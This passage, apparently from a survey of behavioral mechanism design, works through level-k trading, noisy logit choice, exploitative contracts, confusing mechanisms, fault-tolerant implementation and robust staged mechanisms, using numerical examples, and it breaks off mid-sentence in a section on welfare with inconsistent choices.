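
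Crawford applied the model to the trading game described earlier, in which a buyer and a seller name prices at the same time and trade at the midpoint. Their values are again evenly spread from $0 to $100. Suppose a level-0 player names any price in that range with equal probability. A level-1 buyer with value *v* who offers *b* then expects to trade with probability *b*/100. The asking prices below *b* average *b*/2, so he expects to pay 3*b*/4. His expected gain is *b*(*v* − 3*b*/4)/100, which is largest at *b* = 2*v*/3. Similarly, a level-1 seller with value *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 33.33 dollars.

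A level-2 buyer thinks he faces this seller, who never asks for less than $33.33. If his value *v* is above that, he offers 2*v*/3 + 11.11 dollars, which is more than a level-1 buyer would offer. A level-2 seller thinks buyers never offer more than $66.67, so if her value *c* is below that, she asks for 2*c*/3 + 22.22 dollars.

In the equilibrium described earlier, a buyer who values the item at $60 and a seller who values it at $40 don't trade. They also don't trade at level 1, where the buyer offers $40 and the seller asks for $60. At level 2, the buyer offers $51.11, the seller asks for $48.89, and they trade at $50.

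| Traders | Gap in values needed for trade | Share of possible gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both level 1 | $50 | 50% |
| One at each level | $33.33 | 74% |
| Both in equilibrium | $25 | 84% |
| Both level 2 | about $16.67 | 92% |

Crawford's figures imply 25% for two level-1 traders, but his own condition for trade gives 50%. Two level-2 traders exceed Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit of 84% because each wrongly expects the other to demand a favorable price, and so asks for less.

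### Does the limit on trade survive?

Whether a designer can take advantage of predictable mistakes depends on what she knows and what she requires of the rules. Crawford considered rules under which traders report their values and honesty is the best reply at their level of reasoning. If the designer knows each trader's level, she can favour trade in cases that the traders wrongly think unlikely. Such trades produce gains but hardly affect a trader's temptation to misreport, because he doesn't expect them. In theory, this can allow every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. But it works only if traders are badly wrong about each other's values, and Crawford's calculations suggest that such cases are rare.

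If the designer doesn't know the participants' levels, honesty has to be the best reply at every level. Crawford found that, apart from special cases, the best rule is then a fixed price, which makes honesty a dominant strategy. One special case is evenly spread values, where the usual 84% is still possible.

In *Level-k Mechanism Design* (2016, published in 2019), De Clippel, Saran and Serrano allowed any rules, including ones under which participants don't report their values directly. But they required the rules to produce the outcome that the social choice function prescribes for each combination of types, whatever level each participant has, from 1 up to some maximum of at least 2. They proved that the function must then be Bayesian incentive-compatible, as in the standard theory.

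The proof starts with a level-2 participant of type *tᵢ*, who makes a best reply to level-1 opponents. The rules must work for this combination of levels, so her message leads to the outcome *f*(*tᵢ*, *t₋ᵢ*). If she sent the message that a level-2 participant of type *rᵢ* would send, she would get *f*(*rᵢ*, *t₋ᵢ*). Since her own message is a best reply, she doesn't prefer the other message's outcomes on average, which is the Bayesian condition. The argument doesn't depend on how level 0 behaves, so the condition would hold even if the designer could choose that behavior. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit therefore still applies.

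The level-2 traders escape the limit because their outcomes differ from those of level-1 traders with the same values. De Clippel and colleagues doubt that a designer should treat people differently for reasoning further ahead, since how far ahead people reason is no evidence of what they want. In *Mechanism design with level-k types*, Terri Kneeland found that efficient trade is always possible under a more permissive definition. Crawford explains that, in Kneeland's result, the designer may ask traders for their levels as well as their values, and may treat traders at different levels differently.

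| Analysis | Does the designer know the levels? | May outcomes depend on them? | Can every worthwhile trade happen? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crawford, first case | yes | yes | rarely |
| Crawford, second case | no | only if honesty is best at every level | no |
| De Clippel and colleagues | no | no | no |
| Kneeland | no, but the rules can ask | yes | yes |

The assumption about level 0 matters more for which incentive-compatible goals the designer can achieve. If level 0 tells the truth when asked for its type, De Clippel and colleagues' condition is essentially sufficient as well as necessary. If level 0 ignores its own type, some harmless goals become impossible. Suppose two colleagues each hold half of a clue, which reads either *a* or *b*. Both want to turn left if the halves match and right if they don't. A level-1 colleague thinks the other's message has nothing to do with the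 other's half of the clue, so she sees no reason to send one message rather than another. No mechanism can guarantee that they turn the correct way, even though they want the same thing.

*Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (Rubbini, 2023) shows that, even when people's expectations may be wrong, the incentive condition holds whenever, for each type of each participant, at least one pattern of play that the model allows leaves her with no reason to imitate another type. If the designer wants a single outcome for each combination of types, every pattern of play must lead to the same outcomes, so one such pattern is enough to prove the condition. Revenue equivalence and the limit on trade then also hold. An exception is *cursed equilibrium*, in which people underestimate how much others' actions depend on what those others know. They may not realise that they could gain by imitating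 another type, so the designer may be able to achieve goals that are not incentive-compatible.

### When the honest version behaves differently

The revelation principle assumes that people who respond correctly to a mechanism will also respond correctly to the version in which they report their types. If their errors depend on the format, the two versions can give different results.

Suppose a trading platform asks both traders for their values and makes the equilibrium offers on their behalf. Nothing changes for traders who play the equilibrium. But a level-1 trader now assumes that the other trader's report, rather than his price, is random. Values are evenly spread, so honest reports look just like random ones, and the level-1 trader's best reply is to be honest. Level-2 traders expect honest reports, so they are honest too. The platform achieves 84% of the possible gains at every level.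 When traders name prices themselves, two level-1 traders get 50% and two level-2 traders get 92%.

The platform can't keep the 92% by asking people for their values and then making level-2 offers for them, because level-2 people wouldn't always report honestly. In that game, a level-1 seller would overstate her value by about $6. A level-2 buyer with a value of $60 would expect this and report about $56.

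The designer can also change expectations by limiting the prices traders may name. Suppose she bans offers above $75 and asking prices below $25. The ban makes no difference in the equilibrium, because nobody needs such prices to trade. But if level-1 traders expect the other side to choose at random among the permitted prices, they become less demanding and their result rises from 50% to 84%. Crawford knows of no direct evidence that traders form expectations this way, though he notes that menus have similar effects in marketing.

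### Choices that follow no ranking

Some people's choices don't fit any stable ranking. Suppose a shop offers Dana a small heater for $100 and a medium one for $200, and she takes the small one. If the shop adds a large one for $300, she takes the medium one because it is now the middle option. A ranking that fit both choices would have to put the small heater both above and below the medium one, which is impossible.

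Geoffroy de Clippel's *Behavioral Implementation* (2014) extended Maskin's theory to people like Dana. Given the other participants' messages, each participant can reach a set of outcomes by changing her own message. De Clippel assumed only that the designer knows what she would choose from each such set in each state, and asked when every equilibrium gives an outcome the designer wants.

His condition, *consistency*, replaces Maskin monotonicity. If the designer wants outcome *x* in some state, each participant must have a set of options from which she would choose *x* in that state. These sets must also be such that, in any state where the designer doesn't want *x*, at least one participant would choose something else from hers. Otherwise *x* would still be an equilibrium outcome. If people do have rankings, the designer can give each of them every option they rank no higher than *x*, and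 the condition becomes Maskin's. For Dana, the designer has to find a set that works. With at least three participants, consistency and some further conditions are sufficient.

This example also shows that an option can affect Dana's choice even if she never takes it. If the designer wants her to take the medium heater, the large one has to stay on the list. A direct mechanism contains only the messages that some type would send, so it may leave out the large heater. Dana will then take the small one.

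### Noisy choices

*Logit choice* describes people who usually choose well but sometimes slip, and who make expensive slips less often than cheap ones. If option *a* is worth *u*(*a*), the probability of choosing it is

exp(*βu*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*βu*(*b*)),

where the sum covers all the available options *b*. When *β* is zero, every option is equally likely. As *β* grows, the best option becomes almost certain.

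Suppose a seller with no other use for an object offers it at a price of *p* dollars to a buyer who values it at $40. The buyer accepts with probability 1/(1 + exp(*β*(*p* − 40))), where a smaller *β* means noisier choices. The price that earns the seller the most on average depends on *β*.

| *β* | Best price | Chance that he buys | Average revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | $40 | 100% | $40 |
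| 1 | $36.43 | 97% | $35.43 |
| 0.1 | $32.08 | 69% | $22.08 |
| 0.05 | $40 | 50% | $20 |
| 0.02 | $74.89 | 33% | $24.89 |

With a little noise, the seller lowers the price so that buying is clearly the better choice. With a lot of noise, the price hardly affects what the buyer does, so she raises it far above the object's value and profits from his errors. In the last row, he loses about $11.60 on average. A real buyer would probably notice a price of $75 sooner than the formula implies, and the calculated price is best only if the formula is accurate. If she charges $74.89 and *β* is really 0.1, she earns about $2 on average instead of the $22 she would earn at the best price for that *β*.

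The designer can also keep the rules the same and change what people are told. Suppose a shop sells two poor products, one that would leave a buyer $1 worse off and one that would leave him $9 worse off. A buyer who never errs buys neither, however the shop labels them. If *β* is 1 and the labels distinguish the products, he buys the $1-loss product 27% of the time and the other almost never, an average of about 13%. If the labels don't distinguish them, he expects to lose $5 on either and buys less than 1% of the time.

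*Rationality-Robust Information Design* (Feng, Ho and Tang, 2023) proves a general version for a sender who cares only about which of two actions the receiver takes. The best policy groups the good cases under one label and reveals each bad case separately. The more accurate the receiver is, the more cases the sender should group together. A sender who knows nothing about *β* can use the best policy of this form for a receiver who never errs and still get at least half of what she could get by knowing *β*. But if her payoff also depends on the case, as when some products earn more than others, no policy guarantees any fixed fraction.

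In a game with several participants, each also has to allow for the others' mistakes. Crawford knew of no work that had used the resulting equilibrium model to design mechanisms. He suggested this is because its predictions have to be calculated numerically and depend heavily on the assumed form of the errors.

### Lies that people can't find

Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein's *A Model of Persuasion with a Boundedly Rational Agent* (2012) concerns a speaker who is willing to lie but has trouble working out which lie to tell. A listener publishes a list of rules and grants the speaker's request if his story satisfies all of them. The speaker first checks whether the true story satisfies the rules. If not, he finds a rule that it breaks and changes the fact that violates that rule. If the new story also breaks a rule, that lie fails.

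Suppose a theatre wants to give free tickets to people who have seen all three parts of a trilogy or none of them, but it can't check people's claims. It publishes the six rules in the middle column.

| Parts he has seen | Rule the truth breaks | Story the rule suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | if 1 but not 3, then also 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 1 and 2 | if 2 but not 3, then not 1 | 2 |
| 2 | if 2 but not 1, then also 3 | 2 and 3 |
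| 2 and 3 | if 3 but not 1, then not 2 | 3 |
| 3 | if 3 but not 2, then also 1 | 1 and 3 |
| 1 and 3 | if 1 but not 2, then not 3 | 1 |

Someone who has seen all three parts or none breaks no rule and gets a ticket by telling the truth. Anyone else breaks one rule, and if he switches to the story that rule suggests, he breaks another. If he keeps correcting his story, he only returns to stories he has already tried.

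The theatre could have published the single rule that tickets are free for people who have seen all the parts or none. That rule would accept exactly the same stories, but it would also show everyone which lie to tell. A standard model treats the two versions as the same mechanism, but the speaker in Glazer and Rubinstein's model cheats only under the simple one. The complicated version is a fragile defence, because anyone who works out that "none" always succeeds can tell others.

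### Contracts for people who mispredict themselves

*Behavioral Contract Theory* (Kőszegi, 2014) uses the term *exploitative contracts* for contracts whose main purpose is to profit from a person's mistakes. In a common example, the firm offering the contract knows better than its customer how she will behave.

One reason people mispredict themselves is *present bias*, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In the usual model, a person at time *t* values a stream of satisfactions *u* as

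*uₜ* + *βδuₜ₊₁* + *βδ*²*uₜ₊₂* + ...

Here *δ* is the ordinary discount factor, and *β*, which is unrelated to the noise parameter above, reduces the weight of everything except the present. Suppose *β* is 1/2 and *δ* is 1. Cancelling a subscription takes $6 worth of effort and saves a $10 fee the following week. In advance, she discounts both equally and plans to cancel. On the day, the effort counts as $6 but the fee as only $5, so she puts off cancelling and pays the fee.

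Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler's *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents* (2006) studies a firm whose customers differ in how well they foresee such changes of mind. The firm can't tell who foresees them, but it can offer a menu of contracts and let customers sort themselves. Suppose the customer above values one month of a service at $8 and further months at nothing. She chooses between two plans before either begins.

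| Plan | What she expects if she thinks she will cancel | What she expects if she knows she won't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $8 for one month, ends by itself | gains nothing | gains nothing |
| $1 for one month, then the $10 fee unless she cancels | gains $1 | loses $3 |

A customer who foresees her later choice takes the first plan, which protects her from it. One who wrongly expects to cancel takes the second and ends up paying $11 for something worth $8. The firm gains because it predicts her behaviour better than she does. The fee has to stay below $12, or she would cancel. In Eliaz and Spiegler's model, too, people who foresee their changes of mind get contracts that help them commit, while sufficiently naive people get contracts that exploit them.

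### When confusing rules pay

A firm in this model knows exactly which mistake its customer will make. In *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?*, Jiangtao Li and Piotr Dworczak (2024) showed that a designer may gain from confusing people even if she can't predict what they will do. They assumed only that people avoid obviously dominated plans, whose best result is no better than the worst result of some alternative.

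In the paper's main example, a platform brings together two traders, Ann and Bob, either of whom can sell one unit of an asset to the other. With the paper's figures multiplied by 60, the asset is worth $0 or $40 to Ann and $20 or $60 to Bob. Both values are low 40% of the time, and both are high 40% of the time. The other two combinations each occur 10% of the time. The platform charges the buyer $20 on top of the price.

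Under the best obviously strategy-proof rules, the platform first asks Ann whether she will sell for $0. If she refuses, it asks Bob whether he will sell for $20. If he also refuses, there is no trade. Each sells if the asset's value to them is low and refuses if it is high. The platform earns its fee unless both values are high, so it makes $12 on average.

Now suppose the platform adds a third step. If both refuse, it asks Ann whether she will sell for $40. When both values are high, she agrees and Bob buys. But if the asset is worth $0 to Ann, she no longer has an obvious first move. If she refuses the $0 offer, she may later sell for $40, or Bob may sell to her, and then she pays $40 for something worthless to her. A trade takes place whatever she decides, so the platform always earns $20 and doesn't need to predict her choice.

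Sometimes a designer can add a tempting option that costs her nothing if people ignore it. Suppose an ascending auction lets bidders jump ahead of the clock. When the price is $10, a bidder who values the object at $40 jumps to $35 and wins. Her only rival would have quit at $20, so she pays $15 more than she needed to. The jump isn't obviously wrong, since it might gain her $5, while waiting might gain her nothing. If nobody jumps, the seller earns as much as she would have without the option.

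Confusion doesn't always help. Li and Dworczak showed that for a single object, no confusing auction earns more on average than the best simple one under every way bidders might resolve their confusion. When a seller posts a price to one buyer, adding options generally can't even give the seller a chance of earning more without the risk of earning less, as jump bids do. Confusing rules tend to have an advantage when making the rules obvious to every type would prevent outcomes the designer wants. In one voting example with two people and three options, the best obviously strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship, and a more confusing rule that lets both voters influence the result does better for the worse-off voter.

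### If the prediction is wrong

The risk a designer takes by relying on a model of error varies widely. Li and Dworczak's platform risks little, because more sophisticated traders would still avoid obviously dominated plans. By contrast, De Clippel and colleagues describe an "exotic auction" from earlier work by Crawford and others, which can raise almost any amount if both bidders reason at odd levels but raises nothing otherwise.

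The trading game lies between these extremes. Letting traders name prices works well at level 2 and badly at level 1, while the platform that makes equilibrium offers achieves 84% of the gains at either level. If everyone is at one of these two levels and the organiser pairs them at random, naming prices is better only when fewer than about a fifth of the traders are at level 1. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2017) measured levels with a game in which workers could pay to reveal their productivity. Levels 2 and 3 were the most common, but roughly 30% of players were at level 1 or below and 25% were at level 4 or above. People may reason differently in a market, so a designer can't assume the same shares there.

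Smaller errors in the model, such as slightly wrong assumptions about what participants know, may matter less. In *Continuous level-k mechanism design*, de Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2023) found that making a mechanism robust to such errors is very demanding if participants play an equilibrium, but requires almost nothing extra if they use level-k reasoning.

Learning also makes predictions of mistakes less reliable. Crawford accepts that people with enough experience of similar games tend to reach equilibrium, and defends the level-k model for rules that have to work the first time or are too complex to learn. As level-2 traders gain experience, they should stop making generous offers, and the 92% should fall towards 84%. A bidder who regrets her jump may not jump again. If bidders leave the learning to software, a seller who knows the algorithm may be able to exploit it.

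A designer who predicts mistakes correctly can still harm the participants. The platform with the third step earns $20 whatever Ann does, but if the asset is worth $0 to her and she refuses the first offer, she loses $24 on average. Li and Dworczak measure success by the designer's payoff, which need not include Ann's losses. Shengwu Li gives other reasons for simple rules: they spare people mental effort and the need to trust the designer, and they prevent sophisticated participants from gaining at the expense of others.

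A designer can use people's mistakes without exploiting them. Crawford's designer wants to maximise the traders' combined gains, and level-2 errors increase those gains. In the subscription example, by contrast, the firm's gain comes entirely from the customer's error. A ban on automatic renewal would save that customer $3. It would cost nothing to a customer who knows herself, because she would take the one-month plan anyway.

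## What if some participants may do anything?

A model of mistakes helps only if people make the mistakes it predicts. A designer can instead assume that some participants may do anything, but that there are not too many of them. Computer scientists have long designed networks this way, so that a few broken or hijacked processors can't spoil the result no matter what they send. Programmers can make the other processors follow instructions, but a mechanism designer has to give the other participants a reason to behave as she wants.

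### A limited number of faults

*Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) brought this approach to mechanism design. In its model, up to *k* of the *n* participants may be faulty. Nobody knows who they are, exactly how many there are or what they will do. The other participants know *k* and one another's preferences, but the designer does not know those preferences.

A faulty participant may be confused or malicious, or may care about something the mechanism doesn't offer. Eliaz gives the example of Israeli Arab voters who did not vote in the election between Ehud Barak and Ariel Sharon. They preferred Barak but wanted to punish him for mistreating them, even if this helped Sharon win.

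A *k-fault-tolerant equilibrium* is a set of actions *a\**, one for each participant, that meets the following condition. Take any participant *i* and any group *M* of at most *k* others. Let *M* do anything at all (*a_M*), while the remaining participants *R* keep to their equilibrium actions. Then *i* must still do at least as well by keeping to hers:

*g*(*aᵢ\**, *a_R\**, *a_M*) ≽ᵢ *g*(*aᵢ*, *a_R\**, *a_M*) for every *aᵢ*, *a_M* and *M*.

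Here *g* gives the outcome and ≽ᵢ means "is at least as good for *i* as". If *k* is zero, this is Nash equilibrium. If *k* is *n* − 1, every participant needs a dominant strategy.

Faulty participants affect the outcome directly, so good incentives are not enough. Even in a second-price auction, one careless bid can give the object to someone who doesn't value it most. Eliaz therefore also requires that the designer still get an acceptable outcome when up to *k* participants depart from the equilibrium.

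### Five villagers and a bridge

Suppose a council must decide what to do about an old bridge. Five villagers know whether it is sound or cracked, but the council doesn't. The table shows how the villagers rank the options, from best to worst.

| | Three villagers by the river | Two villagers on the hill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bridge is sound | repair, replace, close | repair, replace, close |
| Bridge is cracked | replace, close, repair | repair, replace, close |

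The council wants to repair the bridge if it is sound and replace it if it is cracked. A majority vote achieves this if everyone votes for their favourite option. But if the bridge is cracked and one riverside villager votes for repair by mistake, repair wins by three votes to two.

Maskin's standard mechanism is even more fragile. Each villager reports the condition of the bridge and names an option. If all five agree, and the option is right for the condition they report, the council adopts it. If four agree on this and one dissents, the council adopts her option instead, provided she would rank it no higher than theirs if the bridge were in the condition they report. This prevents the villagers from agreeing on a lie. If everyone said that a cracked bridge was sound, a riverside villager could dissent and get it replaced. But suppose that four villagers truthfully report a cracked bridge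 and the fifth, in confusion, asks for it to be closed. She ranks closure below replacement, so the council has to close the bridge.

With *k* = 1, if at least four villagers report the same condition and the right option for it, Eliaz's mechanism adopts that option. If only three do, their option still wins unless the other two agree on an alternative that neither prefers to it under the condition the three report. One confused villager can no longer change the result. A hill villager also can't exploit her confusion to get a cracked bridge repaired, because he prefers repair to replacement. Each report also includes a number, and if fewer villagers agree, whoever names the highest number chooses the option. This artificial contest keeps the villagers from settling into disagreement.

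Eliaz proved that this kind of mechanism works if there are at least three participants, *k* < *n*/2 − 1, and the designer's goal is *k-monotonic* and satisfies no veto power. The bound means that the faulty participants plus one other must make up less than half the group. Under this bound, tolerating one faulty participant takes a group of at least five, and tolerating two takes at least seven.

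Suppose a goal gives outcome *c* in one state but not in another. The goal is *k*-monotonic if, in every such case, there is an alternative *b* and a group of at least *k* + 1 participants who all rank *c* at least as high as *b* in the first state, and at least one of them ranks *b* above *c* in the second. Maskin's condition requires a group of only one. The larger group is necessary because *k* dissenters might all be faulty, so the mechanism can't let them overturn a consensus. A dictatorship satisfies Maskin's condition but is not *k*-monotonic when *k* is positive, since the dictator may be faulty. For goals that pick a single outcome in each state and satisfy no veto power, *k*-monotonicity is necessary as well as sufficient.

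Tolerance also brings back some bad Nash equilibria. If all five villagers report that a cracked bridge is sound, a single villager could correct this under Maskin's mechanism but not under Eliaz's. Eliaz considers such a false consensus unstable, because a riverside villager who thinks somebody else may dissent has a reason to dissent too. But if she is sure that nobody else will, she has no reason to. A mechanism built to tolerate *k* = 2 faults also may not work if the participants know that there is at most one.

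### Coalitions and saboteurs

On the internet, one person may control several participants, so a designer may also have to guard against groups that act together for gain. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) studies equilibria that withstand both these groups and participants who may do anything. An equilibrium is *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to *k* participants can make even one of its members better off by departing from it. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) defines an equilibrium as *t-immune* if nothing a group of up to *t* participants does can make anyone outside the group worse off.

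Even when no coalition can gain by deviating from an equilibrium, one person's irrational deviation can hurt everyone else. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) illustrates this with a bargaining game. Suppose each negotiator gets $2 if everyone stays at the table. If anyone leaves, those who leave get $1 and those who stay get nothing. No coalition of any size gains by leaving, but if one person leaves for no good reason, everyone who stays loses the $2 they would have received.

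A *(k, t)-robust* equilibrium is *t*-immune, and no coalition of *k* can gain by departing from it, even with the help of *t* others who may do anything. Nash equilibrium is the case where *k* is one and *t* is zero. Eliaz's equilibrium requires honest play to remain the best reply to faults, but it allows faults to leave the honest participants worse off.

Abraham and colleagues applied these ideas to *secret sharing*. Several people each hold a piece of a secret, such as a password, and need all the pieces to reconstruct it. Someone who withholds her piece while the others reveal theirs will learn the secret alone. Their solution starts with a trusted mediator, who collects the pieces and sends out new ones in each round. With probability *α* the new pieces encode the secret, and otherwise they encode zero, which everyone knows is not the secret. The participants then show one another their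 new pieces, and they stop for good if anyone withholds one.

Suppose learning the secret together is worth $10 to each person, learning it alone is worth $30, and not learning it is worth nothing. Someone who withholds her piece gets $30 with probability *α* and otherwise gets nothing, so she has no reason to withhold if *α* is at most one third. The procedure then takes at least three rounds on average. Abraham and colleagues showed that the participants can replace the mediator with messages among themselves, and that the procedure can allow for *t* people with unexpected preferences, such as altruists who want more people to know the secret.

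More generally, replacing a trusted mediator takes more participants if some of them may do anything. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern worked out how many are always enough.

| Conditions | Participants needed | One selfish deviator (*k* = 1, *t* = 0) | One selfish and one arbitrary (*k* = 1, *t* = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No knowledge of others' preferences | more than 3*k* + 3*t* | 4 | 7 |
| Known preferences and a way to punish deviators | more than 2*k* + 3*t* | 3 | 6 |
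| Cryptography with established public keys, allowing a small error | more than *k* + *t* | 2 | 3 |

With fewer participants than the first two rows require, some mediators are impossible to replace under those conditions.

Adding participants doesn't remove the limits that selfish behaviour imposes. *Distributed Consensus Resilient to Both Crash Failures and Strategic Manipulations* (2012) is about machines that must agree on one value, when some may crash and their owners may prefer different values. If there are at least three possible values, any protocol that resists manipulation has a dictator, even if no machine can crash. This result resembles Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem on voting.

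### Failing at a task

A courier who loses a parcel may have chosen well and tried hard but been unlucky, which is not a mistake in the sense used here. In *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2002) studied how to assign tasks when each worker privately knows her cost and her chance of success.

Suppose a customer values a delivery at $210, and three couriers could attempt it.

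| Courier | Cost of trying | Chance of success | Expected value of delivery minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $30 | 50% | $75 |
| 2 | $100 | 100% | $110 |
| 3 | $60 | 90% | $129 |

The customer should choose courier 3. If he promised a fixed payment for success, all three would claim they were certain to succeed. VCG doesn't solve this if the payment depends on the winner's stated chance of success, because she would overstate it.

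Porter and colleagues base the payment on whether the delivery succeeds. The winner's payment is the value of the delivery if she succeeds, or zero if she fails, minus the net value the customer could have expected without her, according to the others' reports. Here that net value is $110, so courier 3 gets $210 − $110 = $100 if she succeeds and pays $110 if she fails. After her costs, she expects to gain 0.9 × $40 − 0.1 × $170 = $19, the amount she adds to the expected total.

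If courier 1 falsely claimed to be certain of success, he would win the job. He would then receive $210 − $129 = $81 for a success and pay $129 for a failure. With an even chance of each and a cost of $30, he would lose $54 on average. The same payments also remove any reason to accept the job and deliberately fail.

The customer gets $110 whether or not the parcel arrives, so courier 3 bears all the risk. She has to accept a one-in-ten chance of losing $170, which a cautious or poor courier might refuse. She also has to know her own reliability. If courier 1 believes he never fails, he will take the job and lose money.

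The rule works less well for tasks that depend on one another. Suppose two couriers must each complete one leg of a journey, nobody can replace either of them, and the customer values only the complete trip. The trip is worth nothing without either courier, so each can claim nearly all of its value, and the customer pays almost twice what the trip is worth to him. Porter and colleagues proved that no mechanism for such tasks can make honesty a dominant strategy, assign the tasks efficiently, and ensure that neither the customer nor the couriers expect to lose. They left irrational failures to future work.

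### Threats that someone has to carry out

The staged mechanisms of Moore and Repullo depend on people reasoning correctly about moves that should never happen. Suppose a buyer orders a custom-made machine that will turn out to be worth either $100 or $60 to her. She and the seller will both see which, but a court will not. They want the price to be half the value. This goal isn't monotonic, because buying at $30 becomes no less attractive to either of them when the machine is worth $100, yet the price should then change. No mechanism can fully implement it in Nash equilibrium, but a mechanism with three stages works in theory:

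1. The buyer reports the value. If she says $100, she pays $50.
2. If she says $60, the seller either accepts $30 or challenges her.
3. If he challenges, she pays a fine of $60 and may then buy the machine for $80. If she buys it, the seller gets the fine as well as the price. If she refuses, he also pays a fine of $60 and there is no sale.

If the machine is worth $100, a buyer who has lied and paid the fine still gains $20 by accepting the offer. The seller should therefore challenge her and collect $140. Lying would leave her $40 worse off, whereas honesty earns her $50. If the machine is worth only $60, she would refuse to pay $80, so the seller should not challenge her. In theory, the buyer therefore tells the truth and nobody ever pays a fine.

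Even slight doubt about the value changes the argument. Suppose the two values are equally likely, and the buyer always sees the true one but the seller misreads it 1% of the time. If buyers were always honest, a seller who saw $100 and heard "$60" would conclude that he had misread the value, so he wouldn't challenge. A buyer could then lie safely, so constant honesty can't be an equilibrium. The harm is small here, because in one equilibrium a buyer with a $100 machine lies less than 1% of the time. But Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in 2012 that some arbitrarily small uncertainties prevent even approximately honest reporting under Moore and Repullo's mechanism. They also proved that any staged mechanism for a non-monotonic goal has a bad equilibrium under some equally small uncertainty.

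Ernst Fehr, Michael Powell and Tom Wilkening found a different weakness in a 2021 laboratory study. Buyers and sellers traded under rules of this kind, with large fines for lying and for unjustified challenges. The fines led buyers to retaliate against sellers who had rightly challenged them. In the machine example, a buyer caught lying can refuse the offer at a cost of $20 to herself. Her refusal costs the seller $200, because he pays $60 instead of collecting $140. If he thinks the chance of refusal is above 55%, he does better to accept $30 and leave the lie unchallenged.

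Sellers who fear retaliation challenge less often, and buyers then have less reason to be honest. Fehr and colleagues could explain their results by assuming that people like to return harm for harm. On that assumption, the angry refusal isn't a mistake, and the designer was wrong to assume that buyers care only about money. The researchers used the same assumption to design a new mechanism, which achieved high rates of honesty.

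### Surviving small slips

In *Robust Implementation with Costly Information*, Pei and Strulovici (2021) looked for mechanisms that still work when there are small doubts about the participants. In their main example, a court wants to convict a defendant only if he is guilty. Two investigators can each discover the truth at some cost, and neither normally cares about the verdict. A simple mechanism rewards the investigators if their reports match and convicts the defendant with probability one half if the reports differ.

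Now suppose there is a tiny chance that investigator 1 is the defendant's friend and will always report "innocent". Investigator 2 may receive information that makes her slightly more likely than not to be the friend, and he will then report "innocent" to match her. An unbiased investigator 1 may in turn have reason to suspect that investigator 2 has received such information, and so on. Pei and Strulovici constructed beliefs under which this suspicion spreads to every possible case. Both investigators then always report "innocent", however small the original chance of friendship.

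They solve this by treating the two verdicts differently. The court acquits unless both investigators report "guilty", so an investigator who is biased towards conviction can't convict anyone on her own. The court also pays them more for agreeing on "guilty" than for agreeing on "innocent". If it pays twice as much, and we ignore the cost of investigating, someone who knows that the defendant is guilty will report "innocent" only if she is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Each further step of suspicion must then be less than half as likely as the one before, so all the steps together are less than twice as likely as the original friendship.

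The full version adds a second way of reporting "guilty", with different rewards, to deal with biased investigators who also find investigating very burdensome. It also withstands occasional reporting mistakes and slightly inaccurate findings. But Pei and Strulovici guarantee only that a good equilibrium exists. If the investigators have no stake in the verdict, there is always another equilibrium in which neither investigates. If the chance of unusual preferences is not close to zero, no mechanism can reliably make the verdict depend on the truth.

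### What tolerance costs

The economist Daniel McFadden proposed in 2009 that designers judge a mechanism partly by how well it tolerates behavioural faults. For contracts, he suggested building in experiments and statistically adjusting people's responses, so that the designer can detect when people fail to respond to incentives and limit the damage. For example, an employer could vary a bonus at random among similar workers to see how many respond to it. This approach needs data from many people, whereas Eliaz's mechanism can protect a single decision made by five people.

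What a designer can achieve while tolerating mistakes depends on which outcomes she will accept when someone errs. In *Safe Implementation*, Gavan and Penta (2022) let her specify which outcomes are acceptable in each state if up to *k* participants depart from a Nash equilibrium. If she accepts only the right outcome, she can fully implement only goals that are the same in every state. This is because no single participant can then change the outcome, so nobody has a reason to depart in any state. The same actions are therefore an equilibrium in every state, and their outcome has to be right in all of them. Eliaz avoids this result by using a stronger solution concept, which excludes the villagers' false consensus.

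Even a looser standard can rule out a punishment that the designer needs. In an example from Gavan and Penta, three firms each have a monopoly in their own country, and the third is deep in debt. A regulator can leave the markets alone, open them to competition, or let the third firm go bankrupt and divide its market between the others. Only the firms know how strong demand is in the third firm's country. The regulator wants to leave the markets alone if demand there is weak and open them otherwise.

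When demand is strong, all three firms prefer the status quo to competition, so they would pretend that demand is weak. Only the chance to take over the third firm's market could tempt one of the others to reveal the truth. But a firm that can trigger the bankruptcy by departing from the agreed report could also trigger it by mistake when demand really is weak. If the regulator can't accept that, she has to leave the markets alone even when demand is strong.

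The designer can more easily tolerate participants who may do anything when she can adjust outcomes by small amounts, since small rewards and penalties may then be enough. Gavan and Penta show that, under a standard condition on preferences, she can implement any single-valued goal and keep the outcome as close as she likes to the right one, as long as fewer than half of the participants depart from the equilibrium.

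## Can values be told apart from mistakes?

In the studies of mistakes described earlier, researchers knew what the participants valued or could safely assume it. Usually, though, a designer sees only what people do, and the same choice could reflect either a mistake or what they value. An applicant who leaves a scholarship off her list may have misread the rules, or she may understand them and want to avoid disappointment. The designer should try to change her mind only if she misread the rules.

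Someone who makes a strange choice may have unusual values and be acting on them well, or may have ordinary values and have made a mistake. Economists met this problem when they tried to judge which policies are good for people whose choices conflict, and computer scientists met it when they tried to build machines that work out what people want by watching them.

### Trusting the choices that agree

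Standard welfare economics infers what is good for people from what they choose. This doesn't work when choices conflict, as they do for Dana, who switches from the small heater to the medium one when the shop adds a large one.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed keeping whatever such choices agree on. They describe a choice situation by the set of options *X* and a condition *d*, such as the time of the decision or the way someone presents the options. The condition may affect what a person chooses, but it shouldn't affect anyone's judgement of what is good for her. Let *C*(*X*, *d*) be the options she is willing to choose in that situation. Then *x* is better for her than *y* if

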